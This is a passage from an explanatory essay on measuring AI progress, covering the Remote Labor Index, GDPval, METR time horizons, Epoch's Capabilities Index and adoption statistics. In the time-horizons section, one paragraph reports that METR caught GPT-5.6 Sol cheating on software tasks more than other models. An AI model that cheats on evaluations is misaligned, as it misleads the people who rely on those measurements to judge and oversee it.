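Mercor's comparison with 12 accountants corresponds only to the second row, and it used simplified tasks instead of a random sample of real files. Researchers could draw old tax returns at random and use the tax authority's final assessment as the right answer, much as the Boston physicians used follow-up visits. They could ask small-business owners to prepare a return with a chatbot, to find out how much worse the results are when the user isn't an accountant. They could also give AI to a randomly chosen half of a firm's accountants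 and compare the penalties the two groups' clients receive over the next two years. Penalties are probably about as rare as treatment failures in Nairobi, so that trial would need tens of thousands of clients to detect a modest improvement.

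## Drawing conclusions about progress

Many of the medical studies tested models from 2024, so their results may be out of date. To measure how much AI has improved since then, researchers need at least two results that differ only in the model.

### What has to stay the same

Scores also depend on the tasks, the experts, the graders, the budget and the scaffold. Each row of this table describes a single system, so none of the differences come from a better model:

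| What changed | System and test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra on an earlier and a later version of Agents' Last Exam | 34.2% and 42.6% |
| Experts | MYCIN's lead over the average Stanford specialist and over the best one | 9.5 and 2.5 points |
| Graders | GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, graded by people and by a model | 6.25% and 17.9% |
| Budget | GPT-6 Astra on 68 Erdős problems, with one $300 attempt each and with more money and attempts | 2 and 5 solved |
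| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in two scaffolds | 42% and 78% |

Even one company's figures for the same model and benchmark can change between announcements. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40.5% on Agents' Last Exam. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave it 48.7%. The September announcement lists each model's best score at any effort setting, which may explain some of the increase. It gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 59.3%, which is 10.6 points above Fable 5's September score but 18.8 points above its July score.

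The way designers choose tasks can also make models appear to progress. Suppose they start with 200 tasks and discard the 100 that today's best model passes. That model now scores 0%. A later model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes might pass 30 of the remaining tasks and seem much better. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that Mercor used language models to help make the tasks harder in APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law. The first score on a test built this way is a poor starting point for a trend.

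### From 6 to 38 freelance projects

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, or from 6 to 38 of the 240 projects. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence intervals, but the counts imply 95% intervals of about 1% to 5% for the first score and 12% to 21% for the second. The increase is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

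The speed of the increase is less certain. The second score is 6.3 times the first, but the first is based on only six successes, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 15. A forecast that assumes the same multiple every nine months would be close to a guess.

Many news reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That score corresponds to 35 successes, and it would have fallen to 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The later figure of 15.8% suggests that it passed three of them.

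The increase also reflects the larger budgets and added critic in the 2026 setup. Brand and Burnham add that the first agents had only one hour per project and little relevant software installed. The team extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still completed only 3.75% of projects, so these changes were not enough for a large improvement with that model. Fable 5 may have made better use of the extra time and software, in which case no fixed share of the increase can be attributed to the setup.

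Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 provide a better comparison because both used the new setup. Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, a difference of 7.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the researchers didn't expect most projects to reach either budget limit, so most of this difference probably comes from the model.

The graders' standard could also have shifted. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but two people who each passed a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time by chance. As more work comes close to the pass mark, a slightly stricter or more lenient standard could change the result by several projects. The team could check whether the standard has shifted by mixing some deliverables from 2025 into the next round of grading.

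Scale Labs lists no model newer than Fable 5, so there is no score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work and judged none of them acceptable as finished work. In one, a redesigned engagement ring, Fable 5 did much better than its predecessors, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

### When models pass the human baseline

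GDPval scores rose much further, from far below the experts' level to far above it:

| OpenAI model | Release | Wins and ties | Wins and ties for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | 12.5% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | 38.8% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 5.6 |

The improvement up to GPT-5, which Patwardhan and colleagues described as roughly linear, was about 26 points in 15 months. GPT-5.2 then added 32 points in about four months, and GPT-5.5 added 14 in a little over four more.

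The last of these gains doesn't show that progress slowed, because a score has less room to rise as it approaches its maximum. That maximum may be below 100%. If graders reversed 10% of their verdicts at random, a model that produced better work every time would score only 90%. Brand and Burnham point out that some of the experts' deliverables leave little room for improvement, which also limits how often a model can win.

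The grading may also have changed. Brand and Burnham list 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro as the best score in February 2026 and describe the method as expert judgement. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI doesn't say who graded the work behind the 84.9%. The 74% is therefore the latest top score that can confidently be attributed to human graders.

By April 2026, the best models had similar scores on GDPval. Five of the six models in OpenAI's table scored between 80.3% and 84.9%. The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offers for harder work, scored slightly lower than the ordinary versions.

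Counting only wins preserves more of the difference between strong models than counting wins and ties together. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%, while GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%. The Pro version leads by 10 points on wins alone, but by only 3 when ties are included.

OpenAI soon dropped the comparison with experts from its main tables. The July tables for GPT-5.6 have Elo scores from GDPval-AA instead, and the September tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval score at all.

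To keep measuring progress once models surpass the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. Suppose model A beats experts 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and model B beats model A 60% of the time (1.5 to 1). Multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1, so B should beat the experts about 86% of the time.

This calculation assumes that graders reward the same qualities in every comparison. If B beats A mainly because its slides look better, B may do no better than A against an expert whose strength is correct calculations. Researchers who change the baseline should still compare a sample of the new model's work with human work.

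Barton plots model scores from Mercor's accounting study by release date, against the accountants' average of about 37%. GPT-4o scored close to zero, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. Claude Opus 5 and several other recent models score at or near 100%. Because all the models did the same four tasks, their scores are a useful measure of progress, provided each model had comparable tools and time.

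The date when AI "overtook accountants" depends on which accountants it is compared with. GPT-5 scored far above the accountants' average but below the best participant, who scored about 90%. Once models reach 100%, the tasks can't show whether a newer model is better. They can still show how quickly cheaper models catch up, since some, including Qwen3.5-122B, scored below the accountants' average.

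Barton expects benchmarks to move towards work that was previously impossible or too expensive for people to do. This would leave room for improvement, but researchers would often have no human work to compare the results with. They would need another way to judge whether a result was good, such as checking what happened when somebody used it.

### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures progress by the length of tasks instead of the quality of deliverables. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR tests a model on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

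p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. A 4-hour horizon does not mean the model can work for 4 hours, or that it can be relied on for every shorter task.

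The time-horizon scale has a ceiling because researchers need tasks that the model often fails. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Estimates become unstable near the ceiling. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 8 hours. With *b* still at 1, a model that passes eight of them has an estimated horizon of 32 hours, and passing one more raises the estimate to 72 hours.

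Cheating causes a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Researchers who count cheating as success overstate what the model can do honestly, while those who count it as failure may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

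A more basic difficulty is that longer work is not always harder for AI. When the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they took a professional, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Transcribing music or testing a real-time game may be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models, while models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. If the success rate is the same at every length, *b* is zero and no value of *h* fits the data. A model that succeeds 15.8% of the time at every length has no task length at which it succeeds half the time.

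Two problems limit how far this result generalises. Freelancers reported their own hours, and errors in those reports would make any relationship look flatter. There were also few successes. If a group of 60 projects contained 10 successes, the uncertainty range for its 17% success rate would be about 9% to 28%, wide enough to hide a moderate decline.

Success could also fall with length within every kind of work without falling overall. In this invented example, short projects are mostly music and long projects are mostly coding:

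| | Music | Coding | Mix of projects | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short projects | 10% | 40% | 80% music, 20% coding | 16% |
| Long projects | 5% | 20% | 20% music, 80% coding | 17% |

The longer projects are half as likely to succeed in each field, but the overall success rate rises slightly with length. A similar effect could explain why the line is flat even though win rates in GDPval fell as tasks got longer. A time horizon may therefore work well within software but be a poor summary of remote work in general. If length alone decided success, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete more than half of the Remote Labor Index, whose median project took 11.5 hours.

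Other single-number summaries have the same weakness. Fable 5 solved 56.9% of EuroExec's business questions and 15.8% of the freelance projects, but it met every criterion on only 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks. Both the work and the pass marks differ, so an average of these figures would have no clear meaning. Researchers can report progress more usefully by giving a separate trend for each kind of work and stating what counts as success.

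### Why use can lag ability or grow without it

Deployment figures describe what people do with AI. That depends on what AI can do, but also on its price, whether people have permission to use it, their habits and how their employer organises work.

A lower price can increase the use of AI even when the best available models are no more capable. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Luna nearly matched GPT-5.5's peak performance at less than half the estimated cost. A firm that found GPT-5.5 too expensive might start using AI for the first time with Luna, even though Luna can't do anything that GPT-5.5 couldn't.

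Restrictions can reduce the number of people who can use a model without making it less capable, as happened when the US government limited access to Fable 5. When GPT-6 Astra launched, customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan couldn't use it until an administrator switched it on.

People's use of AI can also change much faster than their results. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its staff's use of tokens for agents had grown about 22-fold in six months, but acknowledged that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. Some of the growth may come from better agents, and some from people leaving agents running on tasks they would once have considered too minor.

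Reorganisation usually takes longest. Brand and Burnham expect that if models approached perfect scores on tests such as GDPval, professionals would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. A firm would then have to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes, and it might have to change its prices if it charges by the hour.

Adoption figures vary greatly with the definition of adoption. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The share of US businesses is lower, and rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe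 may count towards the population figure but not the business figure.

Even wide adoption can have a small total effect. Suppose all firms are the same size, and 22% of them use AI for 10% of their work and save 20% of the time on that work. The saving across all firms is 0.44% (0.22 × 0.10 × 0.20), which would be hard to notice in national statistics. In a press release from Upwork (2026), the Stanford economist Nick Bloom says that most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact so far.

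Usage figures need careful interpretation. In Upwork's own data, new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that freelancers' total earnings in that category rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87). Some of that growth may have come from clients who would previously have bought other services.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also finds that freelance demand is shifting and that clients are asking for new combinations of skills. The Remote Labor Index has to keep the same projects to compare models over time, so it gradually becomes a less accurate picture of the freelance market. Researchers could keep the original projects to track the trend and add a fresh sample each year to estimate how much current work AI can do.

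### Three views of how to judge progress

OpenAI argues for GDPval on the grounds that researchers should measure AI's abilities before their effects appear. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption rates and GDP growth lagging indicators, because electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade. If AI follows the same pattern, governments and workers who wait for productivity statistics will have little time to prepare. Researchers who test ability also don't have to separate AI's effect on the economy from the effects of other changes in the same period.

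The main objection to treating GDPval as a leading indicator is that its tasks are one-shot, so a high score may predict faster drafting without predicting that firms will need fewer professionals. The UK chatbot study showed that results can fall a long way when people have to supply the information themselves. OpenAI can reply that those participants were members of the public, while professionals know what information to give and can recognise a bad answer.

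The long delay also makes OpenAI's position hard to disprove, since its supporters can always say that the effects haven't arrived yet. A fair test would set a date in advance. Researchers could rank GDPval's 44 occupations by their 2025 win rates and measure time savings in each by the end of 2028. If the occupations with high win rates had saved no more time than the others, even after allowing for price and restrictions, that would be strong evidence against treating expert comparisons as leading indicators. The researchers would need the full set of tasks, not just the public ones.

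Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and adopting them, and argue that the later stages are limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factories, for example, gained much of the benefit of electricity only after their owners had redesigned them around it. On this view, when a model beats lawyers on selected tasks, we can conclude little about law until firms have worked out how to use the model reliably.

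Diffusion is good evidence of economic value because firms bear the consequences of what they adopt, but it is a poor warning system. Criminals can misuse a new ability long before most companies adopt it, and government restrictions can keep use low while ability rises. Kapoor has also led work on open-world evaluations, partly to provide early warning, so he clearly doesn't think researchers should wait for diffusion before testing what AI can do.

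Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change. They would be wrong if a new ability led to large gains across many industries within a year or two, without firms first having to reorganise. The evidence would have to show that firms using the technology completed much more useful work, or bought much less human labour, than similar firms without it, not just that the number of users had grown.

A third approach is to combine many benchmarks into an index, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index. The method uses the fact that different models have taken overlapping sets of tests. It estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, so that

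expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 an index value of 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and *a* equal to 0.1, their expected scores would be 50% and 85%. Another 17-point improvement would raise the score only to 97%, but harder benchmarks could still measure it accurately.

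The index can therefore keep tracking progress after scores on individual tests approach the maximum, and one badly designed test has limited influence on it. It also reduces the effect of noise in small benchmarks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam v1.1, the top six agents scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. With 122 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so that test alone can't establish their order.

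Combining tests doesn't remove a fault they share. If most of them use clearly specified tasks that a program can score, the index mainly measures ability at such tasks. Developers also train for popular benchmarks, which could raise many scores at once without improving their models' office work as much. An employer also can't tell from an index value of 167 how often a model's work would be good enough to use.

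A steadily rising index would be a poor gauge of progress in professional work if scores on new, private expert comparisons stayed flat under the same setup. Large, repeated differences between how the index and the comparisons rank models would also count against it. The Decoder notes that Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, behind much older systems, but that difference rests on few successful projects, 3 compared with 6 for the first version of Manus. A convincing test would need many more successes per model, and the index values would have to be published before the expert comparisons began.
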